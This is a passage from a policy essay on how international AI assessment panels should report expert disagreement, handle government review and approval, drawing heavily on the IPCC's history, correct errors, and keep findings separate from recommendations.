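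Leaving out uncertainty can also damage trust later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding changed, the authority kept more trust if it had stated the uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result by Batteux and colleagues. Trust in a government representative fell when COVID-19 vaccines proved less effective than announced, but it fell less among people who had first read a message that expressed uncertainty. AI panels have more reason than most to state uncertainty, because a new model can overturn one of their findings within months.

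People can still exploit a dispute that the panel leaves out. Most AI research is public, so a lobbyist can find the dissenting papers and accuse the panel of concealing them. It is better for the panel to describe the dispute first, including how far it extends. In two climate change experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review, with 714 and 2,167 people, claims of scientific disagreement made readers think that scientists were less certain. "Inoculation", which means warning people in advance about a misleading argument, could eliminate the effect. An AI panel could write, for example, "Members disagree about how fast AI agents will improve, but agree that today's agents sometimes ignore safety instructions."

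Even then, some readers will stop at "members disagree", and a useful policy may fail as a result. Hyde (2025), in *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science*, argues that scientists need to help the public understand how science works if science is to earn the trust it deserves. Some evidence suggests that this understanding matters. Gustafson and Rice cite an experiment by Rabinovich and Morton in which people who saw science as a continuing debate reacted better to uncertainty about climate change than people who saw it as a search for absolute truths. But a panel can't change how the public sees science in a two-page summary.

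### What to put in the summary

A short account of a dispute should begin with what all sides accept, so that readers don't mistake a disagreement about causes for a disagreement about everything. It should then say how many members hold each view, because "some members disagree" could mean two people or nineteen, and readers may guess wrong. In an experiment on a national sample of American adults, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that people gave higher estimates of scientists' agreement on climate change when the agreement was stated as a number than when it was described in words.

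Drafters should next give the reasons for the dispute, though these may not increase trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports that telling people the evidence for a health claim was of low quality reduced trust, and that explaining why the quality was low didn't restore it. That experiment was about weak evidence, not divided experts, but it suggests that drafters should include reasons because officials need them, not to make the panel more popular. An official has to know what the experts disagree about, such as causes, to commission a study.

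Readers also take a dissenter's field and interests into account when they know them. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated the trustworthiness of a scientist who disputed a claim at 3.96 if the scientist had a conflict of interest and 4.95 if not, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Working in an unrelated field had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 5.52 to 3.39, or 0.93 standard deviations. A summary should therefore mention the field or interests of both the dissenters and the majority when these bear on the dispute.

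The imaginary panel that split over young workers' jobs could write:

> Employment has fallen among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. All 40 members accept this. Thirty-one think AI is one of the causes. Six, including both labour economists, think the studies have not ruled out other causes, and three took no position. Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not would help settle the question.

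This passage takes about 60 words. A summary has room for perhaps five or six like it, so the drafters should choose the disputes whose outcome would most affect what governments do, and refer readers to the chapters for the rest.

### Testing a summary on officials

The closest experiments on AI are about its risks, not about how a panel reports disagreement. Huber reported for Neuroscience News that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about AI threatening humanity's existence did not distract people from its present harms. A panel can therefore include both in a summary with less fear that existential risk will draw attention away from present harms. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who saw counterarguments beside arguments for existential risk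 lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Seeing both sides is closer to reading about a dispute, but participants were not shown how many experts accepted each argument.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are not typical, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would read a summary.

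Findings about climate change may not apply to AI either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in June 2025 that Americans saw AI science more negatively than climate science but that their views of it were less political. People may also not expect AI experts to agree, so learning of a dispute might surprise them less than it surprised Aklin and Urpelainen's participants.

Evidence on officials is even scarcer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023 and notes that few studies of attitudes to AI cover political elites. Officials may handle uncertainty better than the public because they have staff to explain it, or worse because they look for a sentence that supports a decision they have already made.

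Before its 2027 report, the UN Panel could test how well officials understand the uncertainty and disagreement in a draft summary. It could give each official one of two versions at random, then ask what the probability terms mean, how many members accept a disputed finding and why the others reject it. The Panel would need about 200 officials to read each version, or slightly more than two from each member state in total, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Budescu and colleagues found, from 27% to 40%.

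## Review, government approval and correction

Officials who test a draft summary can show its writers which sentences are unclear. Governments in the IPCC do far more, commenting on the drafts and then agreeing on the summary line by line. The UN Panel gives governments no part in its text. An AI panel could also give them a role between these two, and the IPCC's experience shows the drawbacks and benefits of government involvement.

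### How the IPCC reviews a draft

The IPCC's procedures, as amended in 2013, set out three stages of review:

1. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for at least six. Governments receive a copy for information only.
2. Experts and governments review the second draft, together with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends a single set of comments.
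3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it.

A review that involves governments should last at least eight weeks, so the three stages take at least 22 weeks, not counting revision time. The UN Panel wrote its whole Preliminary Report in about three months.

In a statement defending its procedures, the IPCC (2010) counted more than 90,000 comments on its 2007 assessment from over 2,500 experts, or about 200 comments for each of the 450 lead authors.

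Review editors check that authors give every substantive comment proper consideration. A chapter's editors normally include a member of the Bureau and an independent expert, and they can't be authors or reviewers of the same material. They report in writing to the governments. The lead authors remain responsible for the final text, so a review editor can more easily expose a poor reply to a comment than correct it.

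The IPCC keeps drafts confidential during review. After governments accept a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. Anyone can then see whether a reviewer raised a problem and why the authors dismissed it, but by then the report is finished.

### Why governments approve only the summary

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, and people often confuse them.

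| Level | What governments do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | Full reports |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the main findings of an assessment, and overview chapters of reports on methods |
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Summaries for Policymakers |

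The IPCC says it does not go through full reports line by line because they are long and technically detailed. Governments usually take a week to go through a summary of about 30 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page report would take about 33 weeks.

There is also a scientific reason for governments not to negotiate the chapters. Approval is supposed to mean that the summary is consistent with the chapters, and authors attend the meeting to check this. If governments negotiated the chapters too, the authors would have no independent text to check the summary against.

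After governments accept a report, its authors may still change a chapter to make it consistent with the summary. This could let a political compromise in the summary affect the science in the chapter. As a safeguard, the lead authors have to list such changes in writing.

### What happens at an approval meeting

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how governments settle a disputed sentence. The report's authors sit on a podium while delegates comment on the text. If a few delegates are unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle". A larger dispute goes to a contact group chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any compromise then returns to the full meeting, which accepts it if no one objects further. If there is no compromise, governments can record their differences or delete the sentence.

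The authors' main power is to refuse a change that would misrepresent their chapter. De Pryck writes that governments generally can't alter a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2007, for example, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but "very likely" stayed in the published summary.

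Authors have much less power to prevent a deletion, because leaving out a true sentence doesn't make the remaining ones false. Their last resort is to threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and agreed on a text the next day.

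Publicity can also restrain governments. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) recounts a 1995 dispute between the climate scientist Ben Santer and Mohammad Al-Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation. Al-Sabban told Santer that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". But Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Delegates usually prefer to put their reservations in the minutes, which far fewer people read.

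Every member state may take part in approval, but a few do most of the talking. By Hughes's count, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions at the three approval meetings for the main reports of the latest completed assessment. Most countries that have attended the approval of a Synthesis Report sent only one delegate, who can attend only one contact group at a time.

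### What governments removed in 2014

The best-known deletion came in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. They removed four figures and all the related paragraphs on how emissions differed between groups of countries.

The dispute was about how to group the countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries, but not developing ones, to limit their emissions. The authors had instead grouped countries by income, which separated fast-growing countries such as China from much poorer ones such as Chad, although the Protocol treated both as developing. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, so a new grouping could affect who would have to cut emissions.

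Both sides cited facts in their written comments on the draft. One side cited an estimate that developing countries had produced 48% of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2010, and argued that it was wrong to place most of the responsibility on developed countries. China replied, in effect, that totals don't account for population, and asked for historical emissions per person. It also complained that the summary emphasised the years from 2000 to 2010, when developing countries' emissions had grown quickly.

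Hughes reports that some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol's division, while developed countries wanted to reconsider it. Opponents of the income groups feared negotiators would use the summary against them. A contact group met over three days without agreeing, and governments deleted the material. In a separate dispute, they also cut text on international cooperation, including a paragraph on how well the Protocol had worked.

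The evidence remained available outside the approved summary. The full report kept its analysis of emissions by income group, and its Technical Summary, which governments don't approve line by line, still has a chart of these emissions. Some of the authors also published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. But the approved summary no longer referred readers to the relevant parts of the report, so a minister who read only that summary would not have known what to look for.

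Participants disagreed about what had gone wrong. Robert Stavins, who had helped draft the text on international cooperation, called the process "exceptionally frustrating" and wrote that government representatives had suppressed text that might weaken their negotiating positions. Other authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers instead of one *for* them. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, three authors who also wrote in *Science*, gave more weight to the political implications of how scientists present data.

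Both criticisms have merit. The objectors were entitled to say that no way of grouping countries is neutral, but removing the figures hid how much the choice of grouping mattered. It would have been better to show emissions by income, by treaty group and per person, so that readers could see the difference.

### Whether approval makes governments own the findings

The main argument for approval is that governments can't easily reject a text they have agreed to word by word. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that governments had approved its latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". Approval can also improve the text. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, found that most government comments made summaries clearer, and that some gave authors a useful "reality check".

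Oil exporters and low-lying islands have opposite interests in climate policy, so if both approve a finding, neither can easily dismiss it as propaganda.

Governments that approve a report's summary may still decline to endorse the report. In 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States then had a statement added to the minutes that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

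Social scientists have also challenged the claim that approval is free of politics. John Houghton, who co-chaired the IPCC's group on climate science, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes to summaries for political or ideological reasons. De Pryck writes that approval meetings involve a lot of arguing and compromising and some bargaining, and that governments can delete a finding or weaken it with vague terms and caveats.

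Approval also makes summaries longer. The summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes suggests that some governments may have wanted this, because a long document is harder to use.

Sometimes governments fail to approve a summary at all. The UN Environment Programme submits the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook* to governments in a similar way. In October 2025, governments could not agree on a summary for the seventh edition, and the scientists published the full report without one.

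### The deadlock over the IPCC's timetable

Governments also control the IPCC's calendar, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that their meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to fail. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting and called it a "profound disappointment".

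The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after Addis Ababa.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
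| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the two faster options, 1 and 4, only the first of the three reports would be ready by then, although all three would be out before the final conference.

Supporters and opponents of a faster IPCC schedule both say they are protecting developing countries. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) records their arguments at a meeting in Lima. Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer", because small ministries struggle with one review after another. India argued that no IPCC rule requires the panel to meet the stocktake's deadline. Vanuatu replied that delay would deprive countries of information before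 important negotiations, and Australia said that countries with few climate scientists of their own rely on these reports. Kenya's complaint about workload is reasonable, but many of the smallest states at the meeting supported the faster schedule.

Governments couldn't agree on how to record their disagreements either. At Lima, Saudi Arabia rejected the report of an earlier session because it used "quantifiers", phrases showing that a view had general support. France objected that readers couldn't tell who had expressed which opinion, and Germany proposed naming the countries, which Saudi Arabia also opposed. If minutes can't show how many governments held a view or which ones, the public learns very little from an objection recorded there.

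The quarrel also affected other business. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that friction at the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, affected discussion of the IPCC's own rules. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter, published by November, in which scientists working on the new reports warned about funding and the timetable.

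On 4 December 2026, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Skea welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". The dispute over the timetable has lasted nearly three years, and governments have not yet begun to approve the main reports.

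The IPCC also lost the support of the US government in January 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered American withdrawal from it and 65 other international bodies. American scientists can still take part because universities with observer status can nominate experts directly, and the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC coordinates these nominations. The loss of American contributors could still be considerable, since Americans made up 14% of the writers of summaries in the previous two assessments, more than any other nationality.

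### Governments and the two AI reports

The UN Panel has no plenary of this kind that could deadlock. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The AI Safety Report, whose chair can overrule governments' nominees, falls between the two models.

Bengio said in February that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, although it had commented on drafts of it and had backed the previous edition. The report was still published because no government had a veto. But many of the leading AI companies are American, and the report may have less influence over them without their government's support.

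In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke describes a trade-off between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Scientists need freedom to report findings that governments dislike, and too much government involvement damages an assessment's credibility. But governments are more likely to use an assessment that responds to their priorities and reflects conditions in their countries, so isolating the work from them completely can make its findings irrelevant.

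That trade-off was behind the dispute between developing and richer countries over governments' role in the UN Panel. Developing countries wanted a say in the Panel's administration, which richer countries opposed, and a larger part in nominating experts. The two sides agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies.

Each side had a fair point. A government with few AI researchers has few other ways to make sure that a global report covers its problems. But governments could also use a channel built for administrative guidance to apply pressure. The IPCC's timetable shows how even a publication date can become political, since a government may want the findings to come out too late for a negotiation.

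### Three options for an AI panel

| Option | Time added | What becomes public | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state review | None | The panel's text | Avoidable mistakes about particular countries, and governments that ignore the report |
| Comments with published replies | About two months | What each government asked for and how the panel answered | Well-staffed ministries dominate |
| Line-by-line approval of a summary | At least four months | The agreed text, but often not who had a sentence deleted | Deletion, dilution or deadlock |

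The two months allow four weeks for comments and four for replies. The four months follow the IPCC's minimum times, with two government reviews of eight weeks each and a meeting of at least a week.

The second option is best for a panel that reports every year. It lets a government that knows its own labour statistics or AI laws correct a mistake, but not remove a finding it dislikes. Publishing the comments also makes political requests embarrassing, as the threat of a footnote did in 1995. If a panel had drafted a sentence about AI reducing young workers' employment, the published record might look like this invented example.

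| Government's comment | Panel's reply |
|---|---|
| Delete this sentence. Opponents of AI will quote it. | Rejected. The comment gives no evidence against the finding. |
| Our statistics office has revised these figures. | Accepted. We now use the revised figures, which show a smaller fall. |
| Add that our retraining scheme has solved the problem. | Partly accepted. We mention the scheme, but we found no study of its effects. |

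Richer countries would probably send most of the comments. Hughes lists the ten governments that commented most on an early draft of the IPCC's 2007 summary of climate science, and only China's was from a developing country. An AI panel could partly correct for this by holding online briefings in each region and accepting joint comments from groups of small states. The panel should judge each comment on its evidence, regardless of how many governments sign it.

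The UN Panel could probably invite comments without a new resolution, because its members would remain free to reject them. To present its next report at the Global Dialogue in May 2027, the Panel would need a complete draft by early March.

Government approval would make more sense for a short statement that governments intended to use as the agreed basis for a treaty. Even then, the panel should publish its own summary first so that readers can see what governments changed.

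### Reviewing short reports quickly

Two months of comments would defeat the purpose of a brief about a recent incident. Oweke notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The AI Safety Report has a similar product, the "key update", which covers developments between full editions. Its writers published two in late 2025, one on AI's capabilities and one on technical safeguards.

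The IPCC's nearest equivalent, the Technical Paper, still goes through two rounds of comments of at least four weeks each. It must also draw on earlier IPCC reports, so it couldn't cover a new incident. The IPCC's labelling is a more useful precedent. A Technical Paper must state at the beginning that experts and governments reviewed it but that the IPCC did not formally accept or approve it. Workshop reports carry a notice that they have not been through formal IPCC review.

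An AI panel could use similar labels. For an urgent brief, it might ask three outside experts to comment within a week, including one who doubts the main conclusion. The first page would then list the reviewers, the date the panel stopped collecting evidence, and any facts that came only from the company involved. If the panel had no time for outside review, it should say so on the first page.

Short reports also need an end date. The panel could promise to review each one after six months and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Otherwise an official might find a report two years later and rely on its description of AI systems that nobody uses any more.

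### Correcting a published report

The IPCC learned the importance of corrections from a mistake about glaciers. A chapter of its 2007 report on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly, and in January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

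Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Line-by-line approval didn't catch the mistake because the date was in a chapter, not in the Summary for Policymakers. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. In August 2010 the Council recommended a stronger role for review editors, among other reforms. That October the IPCC considered a draft procedure for correcting errors, which it adopted in May 2011.

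The correction procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote the report. Nobody can use it to add later research or reopen a difference of opinion. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which passes the claim to the current leaders of the relevant working group. If they think the claim may be justified, they consult the chapter's original authors. If the authors agree they made a mistake, they can usually draft a correction themselves.

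If the authors disagree, the next steps alone can take eight months. The IPCC has two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to reply. If that doesn't settle the matter, the chair has another two months to appoint at least three independent experts, who also have two months. When the authors accept that there is an error but nobody can agree on how to correct it, the IPCC can publish a "Contested Erratum", a notice that describes the claim and leaves the question to a later assessment.

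An AI panel should keep the IPCC's distinction between errors and new evidence but set much shorter deadlines, because its next annual report would be nearly ready after eight months. Two weeks for a first answer and six weeks for an independent decision would be realistic for most claims. The UN Panel does not appear to have published a correction procedure, but its Preliminary Report contains passages on which one could be tested.

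The report's overstated figure for AI's contribution to productivity growth is a plain mistake. The Panel could correct it within days and print the old and new numbers side by side. The passage contrasting American and Danish employment needs more care, because someone would have to check what the Danish researchers found among young workers. The Panel should correct its description of their study if it is wrong. If a new AI system outperforms those in the report, the Panel should leave the original figures in place with their date, since they were not an error, and put the new results in a brief or the next annual report.

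## Separating findings from recommendations

A procedure for correcting factual errors won't catch an accurate sentence that also tells governments what to do. The UN General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" without defining either term. Whether a report meets that standard depends on hundreds of small wording choices, which somebody has to check one at a time.

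### A test for each sentence

An editor can start by deciding which of four things a sentence does. The table gives invented examples about a law that requires AI developers to report safety incidents.

| What the sentence does | Example | Can the panel print it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports evidence | "The country received 6 reports in the year before the law and 40 in the year after." | Yes |
| States what follows if a government adopts a goal | "If the aim is to learn about more incidents, the evidence favours compulsory reporting." | Yes, if the evidence supports the link |
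| Compares options | "Compulsory reporting produces more reports, but voluntary reporting costs small firms less." | Yes, if it covers the effects that each side cares about |
| Tells someone what to do | "Governments should make reporting compulsory." | No |

Many instructions are harder to spot because they don't contain "should" or "must". For example, "Compulsory reporting is the responsible approach" is an instruction to a minister about what to choose. To catch sentences like this, the editor can ask whether someone could accept all the evidence and still reject the sentence because they want something different. A minister who cares most about small firms could accept the figures of 6 and 40 and still deny that compulsory reporting is the responsible approach.

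An editor can find most of the doubtful sentences by searching a draft for words such as "needed", "critical", "essential", "promising", "balanced" and "appropriate". The search will also return purely factual sentences, such as "training a large model needs thousands of chips", so the editor still has to read each result.

### The limits of conditional wording

A sentence of the form "if the aim is X, the evidence favours Y" is useful to governments that have that aim, and others can ignore it. But the aim has to be one that some governments might not share. No government wants irresponsible AI, so whatever follows "if the aim is responsible AI" is a recommendation to every government.

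The verb matters too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its Preliminary Report that "achieving more inclusive AI requires systemic changes across the full AI life cycle". "Requires" means that nothing less would work, which is much harder to show than that such changes would help. To show it, the panel would have needed evidence that smaller changes had failed.

Readers may also drop the aim from a conditional finding, which makes it look like a recommendation. The Panel's members wrote that more inclusive AI requires investment and more representative data. Media Rights Agenda reported this in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* (2026) as "the Panel calls for greater investment in datasets, benchmarks, and AI systems". A panel can at least keep the aim and the measure together in its summary, where journalists look first,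 even if repeating the aim in every sentence would be tedious.

A conditional sentence can also be true but one-sided. Suppose a panel wrote, "If the aim is to detect misuse, the evidence favours monitoring every conversation with a chatbot." That may well be correct, but it leaves out users' privacy. The panel could add a second condition, such as "If the aim is also to protect privacy, checking only conversations that users report does less harm but misses more misuse." Choosing which aims to pair is a judgement about what matters, so the panel should take the aims from goals that governments and affected groups have stated.

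### Three sentences from the Preliminary Report

Section 3.7 of the Preliminary Report covers the management and governance of AI, where experts are most likely to move from findings to advice. The table applies the test to three sentences from that section.

| The Panel's words | What the sentence does | A neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "A balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum" | Tells governments what to do | "Governments have used both binding laws and voluntary measures, such as codes of ethics. There is little evidence of how well either works, alone or together." |
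| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for hosting dialogue | Compares options, but favours one without giving criteria | "A UN platform could include all 193 member states. Smaller venues leave some states out but may find it easier to reach agreement." |
| International bodies like the UN "can play a critical role in coordinating global standards" | Endorses a policy while appearing to describe a capacity | "If governments want comparable safety results for open models, testers would need common benchmarks. Standards bodies, groups of governments and the UN could each coordinate them." |

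The sentence about a balanced approach is the clearest breach. The word "would" makes it look conditional, but the only condition is a wish to be balanced. The sentence implies that a government relying entirely on voluntary codes, or entirely on legislation, has an unbalanced approach. The evidence can't support that judgement, because the members wrote two pages later that evidence on how well governance instruments work "remains thin". Still, the sentence is so broad that few governments would have to change anything to comply.

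The sentence about a UN platform is harder to classify as a finding or a recommendation. "One promising option" leaves room for others, and the members had just listed many, from AI summits to standards bodies. But they called those venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and mentioned no drawback of the UN. They also wrote that "more sustained processes are needed", which is more plainly a recommendation. States had already negotiated how much dialogue to hold at the UN, limiting the Global Dialogue to two days a year. A continuous platform would go further, so the Panel was taking a position on what states had decided. Readers may be especially wary when a UN body finds the UN promising, even if its members reached that view independently.

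The sentence about standards presents "the need for harmonized safety benchmarks" as something everyone accepts. Some governments may prefer to set their own benchmarks, for example to test models in their own languages. The UN's capacity to convene states is a fact, but calling it "critical" adds a judgement about how much states should rely on it.

The same passage on open-source AI contains a sentence that passes: "Gated or retracted access is not possible once a model has been released". Governments that favour open models and governments that fear their misuse can both accept this, and it is directly relevant to deciding whether to allow a release.

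Another sentence avoids making a recommendation only if it is read literally. The members wrote that researchers "consistently advocate" rigorous safety evaluation before developers publish a model. A panel may report other people's recommendations, but an editor should ask whether any researchers disagree. Otherwise a panel could recommend anything it liked by quoting experts who had already recommended it.

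### The AI Safety Report's stricter rule

The UK government gave the AI Safety Report a rule with less room for interpretation: its reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". A member of the UN Panel could argue that calling something a promising option isn't prescriptive, since nobody has to follow it. That argument wouldn't work under the UK rule, which excludes even gentle recommendations.

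The 2026 edition relaxes this slightly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations", which could allow general ones. The summary comes close to making one when it states that "risks must be effectively managed" to realise the full potential of AI systems. The "must" depends on a stated aim, so the sentence is acceptable as a conditional statement. It is still weak, because "effectively managed" could describe almost any policy, and managing risks may itself slow adoption. The next sentence, which gives the evidence that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, would have been enough.

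The other passage is in a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. After describing gaps in risk management, Vaishnaw wrote that they "must be addressed alongside innovation", and that "fair access to compute and data" is essential. A minister is entitled to make these recommendations, and he signed the foreword, so they don't show that the scientists broke their rule. But they appear inside the report, where a reader could easily quote them as its findings. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, but only the British and Indian governments got a foreword. The writers could publish ministers' messages separately, or print a line above each one saying it gives the minister's own views.

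### How much evidence is enough

A report with every recommendation removed would still contain value judgements. According to the United Nations transcript of the July press conference, Yoshua Bengio described truth and preferences as "two different kinds of objects" and said that mixing them distorts truth. Philosophers have argued for more than 70 years about whether scientists can keep the two apart.

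Richard Rudner's 1953 article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* makes the best-known case against separation. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

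After describing dangerous mistranslations into Tigrinya, the Preliminary Report states that the evidence suggests AI systems "are not ready for use in high-stakes settings" unless developers adapt and test them for the local language. Calling a system "not ready" requires a judgement about how much risk is too much.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a medical translation tool has a serious fault, and clinics will use the tool only if the panel calls it ready. If the panel calls a faulty tool ready, mistranslations will harm 40 patients. If it calls a sound tool "not ready", being unable to talk to a doctor will harm 5 patients in a country with many interpreters and 20 in a country with few.

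| | Many interpreters | Few interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from writing "ready" | 0.2 × 40 = 8 patients | 0.2 × 40 = 8 patients |
| Expected harm from writing "not ready" | 0.8 × 5 = 4 patients | 0.8 × 20 = 16 patients |
| Wording that does less expected harm | "Not ready" | "Ready" |
| Chance of a fault at which the two are equal | 5 ÷ 45 = 11% | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |

The evidence is the same in both countries, but the better wording differs between them. Even this calculation assumes that a patient harmed by a machine counts the same as one harmed by the lack of it, and some people would disagree.

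Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will bear its consequences. One finding may inform many decisions, and no single standard of proof could suit them all. In the example, the panel would write "20%", and each ministry would compare that with its own break-even figure. Jeffrey's reply is the best argument for putting numbers in an assessment. The ministry with many interpreters couldn't tell from the IPCC's term "unlikely", which covers 0 to 33%, whether the chance was above 11%.

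Rudner had anticipated part of Jeffrey's answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey could reply that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim. But a panel has to publish a figure, so its members must at some point stop checking and agree on one.

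Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000. Scientists make uncertain choices long before they calculate a probability, and those choices can also lead to harmful errors. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancers makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to the public.

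Researchers testing the translation tool would face the same difficulty. A patient would probably question an offer of "intravenous insecticides", but might not notice that the tool had turned gonorrhoea into diabetes, another error the Panel described. The tool's error rate, and so the panel's "20%", depends partly on whether the testers count both mistakes as dangerous or only those that a patient or nurse would miss.

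Douglas thinks values can help to decide how much evidence is enough, but can't substitute for evidence. A panel member who wants strict regulation can't treat that wish as a reason to think AI is dangerous.

Bengio's separation is therefore a good working rule, but it can't be complete. A panel can report probabilities where it has them, publish the rule it used for borderline cases and show how the result changes under another reasonable rule. For a word such as "ready", it can give the break-even figure. A ministry that regards a missed fault as eight times as bad as a needless delay would know that its threshold for delay is an 11% chance of a fault.

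### Listing options and mapping paths

Panels can be useful to governments without choosing for them. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a government's choices to a preferred one, from an honest broker, who clarifies the choices and, where possible, adds to them. He also warns of "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists promote a policy while claiming to discuss only the science. The phrase "a balanced approach" is a mild example, whether or not the members intended it.

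Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the IPCC's group on cutting emissions, and Martin Kowarsch went further in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They proposed that experts work with policymakers and affected groups to map several policy paths. The map would show each path's goal, means, likely effects and side effects, and value assumptions.

The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat goals. An honest broker can take a government's goal as given and list ways to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch thought people should be able to change their goals after seeing what the means would involve. For example, a health minister might at first want AI translation in every clinic within a year. If an assessment showed that this meant using untested systems for speakers of smaller languages, the minister might decide that speed mattered less.

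Both approaches have problems. Nobody can list every option, so the honest broker has to leave some out, and an obscure option may gain credibility by appearing on the list. Mapping takes much longer and requires more studies of how policies work, which AI research largely lacks. A careful map also doesn't prevent political disputes. In 2014, governments cut parts of the summary by Edenhofer's IPCC group because they disliked the way it grouped countries. A panel with three months to write a report could list options for most topics and save a full map for one or two thematic briefs.

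### Does the "evidence dilemma" favour early action?

Both AI reports say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", but they describe it differently. In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that governments need evidence for important decisions, but by the time it exists, "it might be too late to make them". In Section 3.7, the panel added that deciding now means deciding with "insufficient scientific grounding". Neither passage mentions what could go wrong if a government acts on poor evidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting can leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

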